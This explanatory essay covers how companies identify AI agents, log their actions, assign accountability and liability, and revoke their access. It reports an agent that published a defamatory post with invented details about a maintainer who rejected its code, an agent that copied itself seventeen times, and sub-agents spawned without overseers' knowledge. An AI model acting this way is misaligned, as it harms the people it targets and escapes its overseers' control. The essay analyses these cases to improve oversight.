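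Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype implements only part of this, without the context condition. They also identify an unsolved problem, which is confirming that the software later carried out the same action the system approved. Even if that were solved, the proof would show only that a claim was permitted, not that Alice wanted it.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

Signatures protect individual messages, but somebody who controls a log can still delete entries. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. If eᵢ is entry number i, the system calculates

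hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values together. Changing entry 500 changes its hash, which changes the hash of entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with full control of the log could hide a change to an entry by recalculating the whole hash chain. To guard against this, the company can send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. The administrator could then secretly alter only the entries written since the last hash was sent. This probably helps most when the company itself is under suspicion, because a regulator or customer doesn't have to take its word that the log is intact.

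The chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. If the expenses agent writes its own log and leaves out the invoice, the chain will preserve the incomplete log. The recording software therefore has to run outside the agent's control.

### How often companies can tell agents apart

The most widely repeated figures on shared credentials, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, are that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. Both figures seem to come from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. Claw Times, relaying a report by the technology site VentureBeat, attributes the 45.6% to Gravitee's survey. But The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, credits both figures to a report by another company, AGAT Software.

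The sample is also uncertain. The Nexus Guard reports more than 900 executives and practitioners, but a method statement in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes a polling firm's December 2025 survey of 750 technology leaders, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom. These may be two different surveys.

According to The Nexus Guard, 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys when agents authenticate to each other. If this wording is right, the figure doesn't support the broader claim that nearly half of organisations run their agents on shared keys, because a team could use shared keys between agents and still give each agent a separate identity for reaching the company's databases.

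The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 200 organisations, commissioned by the identity company Aembit. It found that 43% relied on shared service accounts for agents and 52% used workload identities. More than two-thirds couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Aembit explains that a system may be able to confirm that an action was authorised but not whether a person or an agent started it.

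The other survey, which the Alliance ran for the identity company Strata, asked how agents authenticate. Strata reports that 44% of respondents used static keys, 43% used usernames and passwords, and 35% used shared service accounts. These figures total more than 100%, so respondents could choose more than one method, and an organisation that uses a shared account for one minor agent may count the same as one that uses shared accounts for all its agents. In the same survey, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access.

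All three sponsors sell products that address the problem they measured, and the answers are the respondents' own impressions. Still, shared credentials are probably not rare, since different questions put to different samples produced broadly similar numbers. None of the surveys measured how many agent actions a company would fail to trace. Researchers could measure that by picking actions at random from companies' logs and checking how many of the five questions an investigator can answer for each.

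Public code repositories let outsiders see how people credit agents' work. For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents. Researchers can find these contributions through visible traces, such as an agent's own account or a line crediting it as co-author, but they will miss work that a developer submits under her own name after removing those traces. Git, which most of these projects use to record changes, lets people enter any author name, so a credit line is weak evidence that an agent did the work, and the lack of one is even weaker evidence that no agent was involved.

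### Identifying agents to outsiders

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early plan for dealing with these problems. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to provide it: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring of agents while they act, and logs of what they did. It also considers how to handle agents that people run on their own equipment, where no central provider can apply these measures, and warns that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

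Identifiers have advanced the most since then, mainly inside companies. Entra now creates them automatically for many business agents, and NIST says many suppliers are building registries and credentials for agents. Research systems such as Progent go beyond monitoring and check each action before the agent takes it. Logging has improved less evenly. Transaction tokens would help within a company, but their specification is still a draft.

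Outsiders have gained much less. An online shop can't look up a customer's agent in another company's directory. NIST says businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if the agent has the consumer's password. Work on agent credentials linked to a user's identity is still early, and public identifiers raise the privacy problems that Chan and colleagues expected. Disputes over an attack on a software maintainer and over shopping on Amazon show what outsiders can and can't establish without such credentials or identifiers.

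### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent was responding to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a person who understands any new code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details.

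The agent had its own accounts, so everybody could see which account published the post, but only the operator knew who was running the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent runs on. People can run OpenClaw, the software behind it, on their own machines without registering anywhere.

In a later post, Shambaugh used the account's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have sent the agent an instruction shortly before it published the attack. Shambaugh also asked anyone claiming to own the agent to prove it by posting a unique key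 from one of its accounts. Posting the key would show current control of that account, but not who had controlled it a week earlier.

The operator then came forward anonymously. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to contribute to scientific software, on a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described supervising the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent also switched between models from several suppliers, so no single supplier had a full record of its work.

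The operator's statement only partly established how the agent was configured. It included the file that defined the agent's personality, which told the agent not to "stand down" and described it as a programming god. But the file also invited the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. Without dated copies, nobody outside could tell what the file had contained on the day of the attack. The agent's own account didn't help, because in one comment it described guidance from its operator and also claimed to have deployed itself.

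Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The first explanation seems most likely. The agent was already posting regularly to its own blog, and it later published an apology, which doesn't fit well with a deliberate campaign. But some of the evidence comes from the anonymous operator, who had a reason to play down their part. Even if nobody ordered this post, the operator had given the agent general permission to publish replies and kept it running for six days afterwards.

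Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so better evidence may no longer exist. GitHub's records were more useful than anything the operator supplied because the operator couldn't alter them as easily, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account. A log of the operator's messages, with its hashes stored elsewhere, could have largely settled who gave the instruction, but an individual running an experiment had little reason to keep one.

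### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the matplotlib case, people could see the agent but not the person behind it. Amazon has the opposite problem with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant shops through a customer's own Amazon account, so Amazon knows who the customer is but may not know that an agent is acting for her.

Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a short piece of text identifying the browser software, that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for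 failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

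On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The dispute was over who "accessed" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The judges concluded that the user was probably the one gaining access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

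This ruling assigns the access to the customer for the purposes of one law, but Amazon's logs remain as ambiguous as before. If a customer disputes an order, Amazon may still be unable to tell whether she chose the wrong product or the assistant misread the page. McCarthy also quotes the court as saying that it wasn't creating a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that courts remain unsure who takes the legally significant actions online.

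There are good arguments for and against requiring agents to identify themselves. A truthful label would help Amazon investigate mistakes and fraud. It would also let Amazon exclude every agent it dislikes, including ones its customers have chosen, and the appeals court worried that an injunction would reduce consumer choice. A user-agent string would be a poor way to enforce the requirement, because an agent can send the same string as an ordinary browser. A signed credential would be harder to fake, but Amazon couldn't assume that every visitor without one was human.

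Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. At that point, no court in the case had decided whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

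Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse well enough to show its users a warning, so a website can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself.

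## Who answers for an agent's actions

Knowing which agent acted doesn't settle who has to answer for the action. Suppose a supplier updates the model behind the pay agent, the new version misreads one timesheet format, and the agent underpays 40 warehouse workers by £50 each. With complete logs, an investigator can find out within an hour which copy of the agent made the error, which model it used and whose request it was acting on. But the logs don't show who should have caught the error or who has to put it right.

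People often treat four separate ideas as one here.

| Idea | Question | In the pay case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | What produced the error? | The agent, running the new model |
| Being responsible for the system | Whose job was it to keep the agent working? | The engineer who maintains it |
| Being accountable | Who must answer for it and bear consequences? | The payroll manager, if the company gave her that role |
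| Being legally liable | Who must pay or face a penalty under the law? | The company, which owes its staff their wages |

The company owes the wages even if nobody was careless. The engineer may have tested the update properly and still missed the error. The payroll manager may have to explain herself to the board without personally owing the workers anything.

The agent appears only in the first row. It owns nothing, so the company would pay any fine imposed on the agent. Deleting the agent would stop the error but wouldn't compensate anybody. Retraining it might prevent the next error, but somebody has to order and pay for that repair.

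Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose binding each agent's actions cryptographically to a human who answers for them. One threat they list is that owners will disclaim their agents, and they want collateral committed before an agent acts. Their proposal would have helped in the matplotlib case, where nobody knew who the operator was. Still, if the human on record is a junior clerk who clicked "approve" on a setup page, the clerk shouldn't necessarily have to pay for what the agent did a year later.

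### Naming a sponsor

Companies can keep a central registry of their agents that names an accountable sponsor for each one, as in Microsoft's Entra. The sponsor has a different job from the technical owner, who keeps the agent running. For example, a payroll manager who sponsors a pay agent can decide whether the company still needs it without knowing how to restart it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a registry of this kind in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity, issue and track all identities centrally, and tie each one to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also advises them to record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person.

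One of its case studies describes how PwC Singapore divides the work for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for the responsible use of the system and proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, an engineering group builds and monitors the agents, and staff must check a draft before using it. This division is sensible because the person who can judge a report seldom knows how to configure access rights. But with four parties involved, each can blame another after a mistake, so it helps that the use case owner answers for the use of the whole system.

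A registry also makes the company choose a name before anything goes wrong, when people have less reason to avoid the job.

### When the sponsor leaves, lacks control or has never heard of the agent

Suppose the payroll manager leaves in June and the agent underpays the workers in August. The registry still lists her as the agent's sponsor, but she no longer works for the company and can't see its records. The company still owes the wages, but nobody inside it has to answer for the mistake. Naming a post, such as "head of payroll", helps only if somebody fills the post promptly. Passing her agents to her line manager gives them a new sponsor at once, but someone who inherits 30 agents by email may not know what any of them does. It would be better to require the new sponsor to accept each agent individually, with the department head answering for it until then. Agents that nobody accepts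 are a matter for deprovisioning.

A company can also make an agent's authority depend on something its sponsor does regularly. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy infrastructure, contributed an example to IMDA's framework. Before each monthly cycle, its payroll agent needs the human resources director to sign an authorisation that lists the employee records it may use and caps the total bank transfer. If the director left and nobody took over, the next run shouldn't start, and the company would notice quickly because employees wouldn't be paid.

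In the second case, the payroll manager is still there, but she became the sponsor only because a form required a name. One Saturday the agent starts sending wrong payments. She sees the complaints on her phone but has no permission to disable the agent. The IT desk is closed until Monday, so she is accountable for the agent but cannot limit the damage over the weekend.

Giving her a stop button would help, but she may have too many agents to watch. Spending five minutes a month on each of 200 agents would take her almost 17 hours. An agent can also make hundreds of changes in seconds, so she also needs automatic limits, such as a cap on payments per hour. IMDA suggests that systems refuse an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached.

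In the third case, agents create other agents. Suppose the expenses agent creates a helper to translate foreign receipts, and that helper creates another to convert currencies. Nobody at the company knows that either helper exists. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials down such chains, and that organisations rarely assign accountability for them explicitly.

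IMDA's option of tying an agent to a supervising agent helps trace what happened, but a supervising agent can't be held accountable, so the chain has to end with a person. The simplest rule is that each new agent inherits the sponsor of the agent that created it, and its record names that person directly. If the translator's record named only the expenses agent, retiring the expenses agent would leave the translator without a sponsor.

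When a helper agent inherits the sponsor of the agent that created it, a named person is responsible for it but may not know it exists. In Arbel and colleagues' story of the home agent that made seventeen copies of itself, this rule would have made the user the sponsor of eighteen agents without his noticing. The sponsor should therefore approve the creation of helpers in advance and set limits, so that she answers for a decision she actually made. She might allow three helpers at a time, bar them from creating more, and require them all to shut down when the task ends.

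### The sponsor as scapegoat

A registry can make matters worse by giving people someone to blame who couldn't have prevented the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human responsible who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

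One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The clogged pipe at the start of the accident had also been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

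The human in the crumple zone is sometimes at fault. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

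An agent's sponsor could easily end up in the same position. She sees only the agent's summary, approves it, and takes the blame for what it left out. Her employer may find this convenient, since disciplining one manager is cheaper than rebuilding the agent.

Elish's objection is right about sponsors who have the title but little control over the agent. It is a weaker argument for having no sponsor, because blame would then probably fall on whoever used the agent last, who often has even less control.

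To answer for the agent in practice, the sponsor first has to know what it is for, what it can access, what mistakes it has made and when its model or tools change. In the pay case, a notice about the new model would have given her a reason to check the next run.

The manager who sponsors an agent also needs the power to stop it or narrow its permissions without asking the people who benefit from keeping it running. That power should include refusing to sponsor an agent at all. If no informed manager will sponsor an agent, the company has reason to doubt that it should deploy it.

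Finally, she must face consequences for neglecting the job, in proportion to what she could have known and done. The cost of errors should come out of the budget of the department that uses the agent, so that the people who decide how much time she gets for oversight bear it. If someone above her withheld the knowledge or power she needed, that person should be accountable instead, so the executive who refused her a stop button should answer for the Saturday payments.

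### Programs as instruments

A company can largely decide how to divide accountability among its staff, but the law determines liability. Agency law covers a person (the agent) who acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control, and it seems well suited to AI agents. If an employee carelessly injures somebody while doing her job, her employer generally has to pay, even if the employer was careful.

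Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, only a person can be a legal agent. Its commentary describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets programs form contracts without any person reviewing the terms. A company therefore can't get out of a purchase merely because its software placed the order.

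Treating an agent as a tool can make it harder for someone it injures to win a claim. An employer is automatically liable for a careless employee, but the victim of a faulty tool often has to prove that a person made, used or maintained it carelessly. The Restatement's commentary describes programs as they were "at present", in 2006, which leaves room for courts to take a different view of software that chooses its own actions.

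### Air Canada's chatbot

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

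Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

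The decision is well known but narrow. Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision gives little indication of how much testing would have been enough. The chatbot's developer wasn't a party, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether it should share the cost. The case also concerned wrong information, not an action such as cancelling somebody's booking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind the courts.

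### California's ban on one defence

California has since ruled out a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) added *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant using the defence successfully and cited Air Canada's argument as an attempt. Relying on a press report, the committee attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but Rivers had used it to describe the airline's argument. The committee also stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

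The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this concern by allowing evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

A company that is sued can't claim that the agent acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Whether that argument succeeds will depend largely on how specifically the court describes the harm. Even if nobody could have predicted that the pay agent would misread one timesheet format after one update, it was predictable that the agent would sometimes get someone's pay wrong.

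### Deployers' duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and immediately report serious incidents. Employers must inform affected workers before using such a system at work.

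The oversight rule covers much of what a sponsor needs. A manager who can't stop an agent hardly has the authority the rule requires, so a company would break the rule by appointing her as overseer. Because the duty falls on the company, she has some protection from being blamed for failures she had little control over.

None of this applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the new dates: December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those connected with products covered by existing EU safety rules.

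Many business agents will stay outside Article 26 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "agent", and that an agent's legal treatment depends on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices generally isn't, unless it also does something like judging creditworthiness. Alice's expenses agent would therefore probably be exempt. The definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, which might exempt someone running an agent as a hobby.

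Who compensates a victim depends on rules outside Article 26, including national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, under which people can claim compensation from the maker of defective software.

### When developer, deployer and user are different

Suppose Alice's company rents its expenses agent from a software firm, which built it on a model from another supplier. Alice asks the agent to bill a client £300 for the Leeds trip, and it bills £3,000. The client's system pays automatically, and the client runs up £400 in overdraft charges before anybody notices.

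The client would turn to Alice's company, which sent the invoice and received the money. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the company couldn't tell the client to pursue the agent instead. Returning the extra £2,700 should be uncontroversial. The £400 is harder, because the client may have to show that the company was careless, and the company may reply that the client should have checked the invoice.

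The company might then try to recover its loss from the software firm. If California law applied, each business could argue that the others were at fault, but none could blame the agent. Nannini and colleagues note that the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer can be three separate organizations with different legal duties. In practice, the contract between the company and the software firm may matter most, and a supplier that writes its own terms has good reason to limit its liability.

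Alice is unlikely to have to pay the client herself if she used the agent as her employer intended. She may still get the blame at work, particularly if a log shows that she clicked "send".

### What Singapore asks of organisations

IMDA's framework mostly covers what organisations should arrange before such a dispute. The government launched it on January 22, 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

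In its framework, IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare users for their responsibilities. Senior leaders should set the permitted uses, product teams should build and monitor the agents, security staff should test their defences, and users should follow the rules and report problems. Contracts with outside suppliers should set out each side's obligations, and organisations should ask for features such as separate agent identities and logs of tool use. If a supplier can't provide them, IMDA advises finding an alternative or giving the agent less access.

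Dayos, a business-software company, divides decisions about IT requests between people and an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. This is Dayos's own account, and it gives no error rates.

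IMDA also recommends checking the human reviewers. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Very few changes or very quick approvals may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals, but few changes could also mean that the agent's proposals are good. A better test would be to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

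The framework covers consequences in less detail than the tasks it assigns. A company could follow it closely and still have no rule for what happens to a leader who ignored repeated warnings.

### Should agents have legal duties of their own?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that agents should be designed to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. They focus on high-stakes settings such as government. An agent could bear legal duties without gaining rights or becoming a full legal person.

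An agent might deceive a supplier in a way that would be fraud if an employee did it, though nobody at the company ordered or expected it. Many crimes require intent, so perhaps no person has committed one. The proposed duty on the agent would address this gap by establishing that the act was unlawful, and it would give developers a standard to design for. But the agent can't pay a fine, so enforcement would still have to work through people and companies, for instance by requiring a deployer to show that its agent refuses illegal orders.

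Full legal personhood would go further. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. An agent with its own assets or insurance could then pay the people it harmed.

The main worry about making agents legal persons is that humans would escape responsibility. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). The California committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who fears that those who profit from AI could avoid liability for the harm it does. For example, a company could give an agent £1,000, keep the profits it earns, and leave someone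 who loses £50,000 to sue the agent. Limited liability already allows something similar with subsidiaries, but a subsidiary has human directors whom a court can punish. Compulsory insurance or collateral would reduce the problem, but the law can require either from the deployer without making the agent a person.

This objection counts heavily against personhood but much less against the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, because a duty on the agent need not replace anyone else's liability. An employee who commits fraud at work can be liable alongside her employer. Courts and managers might still come to see the agent as the culprit, so a law creating such duties should also include a rule like California's. The pay agent could then have a legal duty to calculate wages correctly, and the company would still owe the 40 workers their £2,000.

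## Deprovisioning: how an agent's access ends

Deprovisioning means ending an identity by removing its accounts, permissions and credentials everywhere they exist, including in services that other firms run. Once the company has paid its 40 warehouse workers what it owes them, it might retire the pay agent and give the work to another system. An administrator can switch the agent off in seconds, but much of its access could remain.

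### Stopping, revoking, removing and deleting

An administrator who says she has "turned off" an agent may have done any of four things.

| Action | What ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | The agent's current activity | All its keys and permissions |
| Revoking a credential | The use of that key or token | The process, the account and any other credentials |
| Removing permissions | What the account may do in one system | The account, its keys and its access elsewhere |
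| Deleting the identity | The record in the company's directory | Tokens already issued and accounts in outside services |

If she only stops the pay agent's process on Friday, the scheduler may start a new copy for that night's error check, with all the old access. If she only revokes one key, the agent can keep working with another, or get a new token because its account is still active. Removing the account's permission to read timesheets has no effect if the account also belongs to a payroll group that can read them. Even deleting the account may not stop the agent immediately, because some services accept a valid token without checking whether the account behind it still exists.

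Deleting the account too soon can also leave logs with identifiers that nobody can look up, so in a planned retirement it is safer to disable the account early and delete it last.

### Retiring the pay agent step by step

The company could retire the pay agent in this order:

1. List everything the agent has. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises companies to catalogue an AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.
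2. Pause its scheduled jobs and its queue. Someone should look at half-finished actions one by one, because, as Zhou and Zhang warn, a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Here that could mean paying an employee twice.
3. Disable the account so that the agent can't get new tokens.
4. Revoke its keys and refresh tokens. If a reporting tool shares one of the keys, the company has to give the tool its own key first, or the reports will stop too.
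5. Cancel the access tokens already in use where the system allows it. For the others, note the latest expiry time and treat the agent as active until then.
6. End its access in outside services. The bank may have a separate account for the agent, and the payroll manager may have connected it to her calendar herself. Somebody has to remove each of these at the other firm.
7. Retire the sub-agents that only the pay agent used. Those that other agents also use should lose only the authority that the pay agent gave them.
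8. Stop the process on every machine, and delete the scheduled jobs and saved machine images that could bring it back.
9. Sort through its memory. The agent's successor may need to know that it promised someone a correction, but nobody needs the password it copied from an email. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source, so timesheets saved in memory stay readable after the agent loses permission to open the originals.
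10. Keep the logs, the old configurations and a record that marks the agent as retired. Delete the account after a waiting period long enough to cover rare jobs such as the year-end tax run.

The company should then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, and watch for other attempts to use them. A failed sign-in a week later may reveal a program that nobody listed in the first step.

If a thief has the agent's key, the company should disable the account and revoke the credentials at once, before making a list and working through the rest. It should not wipe the machine immediately, because the machine may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. Cutting the machine off from the network and copying its contents limits the damage without destroying the evidence.

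### Why access outlasts the decision to end it

Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they contain the permissions, the expiry time and the issuer's signature. The timesheet service can check such a token by itself, which is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. But this check doesn't detect whether the company has withdrawn the agent's access, so the service accepts the token until it expires.

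Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a formula for how much an agent can still do. If it takes v actions a second, its tokens last L seconds and news of the revocation takes d seconds to arrive, the maximum number of further actions is

N = v × (L + d)

The delay and the token's lifetime add together because the agent might get a fresh token just before news of the revocation arrives. If the pay agent takes two actions a second and the news arrives instantly, a 60-minute token allows up to 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 further actions, and a 5-minute token allows up to 600. The average is half that if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life.

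The delay can be several times longer when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose each exchange produces a new 60-minute token and the authorization server checks only that the old token hasn't expired. The pay agent gets a token at noon, and the company withdraws the agent's authority a moment later. At 12:59, a translation agent exchanges that token for one that lasts until 1:59. At 1:58, a currency agent exchanges the translation agent's token for one that lasts until 2:58. The currency agent can therefore still act almost three hours after the company withdrew the pay agent's authority. In general, a chain of n tokens, each lasting L, can delay revocation by up to n × L.

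The server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlive the one it came from:

new expiry = the earlier of (now + L) and the old token's expiry

All three tokens would then expire by 1:00. The OAuth token exchange standard doesn't require this cap. Checking at each exchange whether the original authority is still valid would also work, because the translator's request at 12:59 would fail.

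### Short lifetimes, live checks and shared signals

Short token lifetimes are the simplest remedy because the services that accept the tokens don't have to change. However, they increase renewal traffic. A company with 1,000 constantly active agents would handle 1,000 renewals an hour with 60-minute tokens and 12,000 with 5-minute ones. Short lifetimes also achieve little if the server automatically renews tokens for an agent that nobody needs any more.

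With a live check, the service checks with the authorization server that a token is still valid before each action. OAuth's companion standard for this is called token introspection. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but every action has to wait for a response. If the authorization server fails, the service must either refuse all requests or accept tokens it can't check. A reasonable compromise is to check live before a payment and rely on the token alone for reading a timesheet. Services can also cache each response for a minute, but an agent taking two actions a second could then take up to 120 more after its token is revoked.

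Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a transmitter, such as the company's identity system, sends signed messages to receivers, such as the timesheet service, when it makes a change. The standard messages cover events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a disabled account. Receivers don't need to check with the transmitter about every action, but the framework leaves it to them how to respond to a message. Both sides must also set up the connection beforehand and agree on how to identify the agent, so a bank that doesn't take part won't receive the messages.

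SCIM is the standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. When the company marks the pay agent as inactive in its directory, SCIM can carry the change to every connected service, which then disables or deletes its matching account. Each service decides what "inactive" means. SCIM can't remove an account that somebody created by hand outside the connection. It also doesn't manage individual tokens, so disabling an account doesn't necessarily cancel tokens already in use.

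These remedies work best together. SCIM can close the accounts, shared signals can prompt services to reject the remaining tokens, and short lifetimes limit the damage if a message gets lost. A live check is worth the delay for irreversible actions.

### When an agent has several sources of authority

Suppose the translator works for both the pay agent and the expenses agent, and passes some of its work to the currency agent. Retiring the pay agent shouldn't stop the translator from reading Alice's foreign receipts. As Surapani and colleagues observe, delegation among agents can branch and merge, so it doesn't always form a simple chain.

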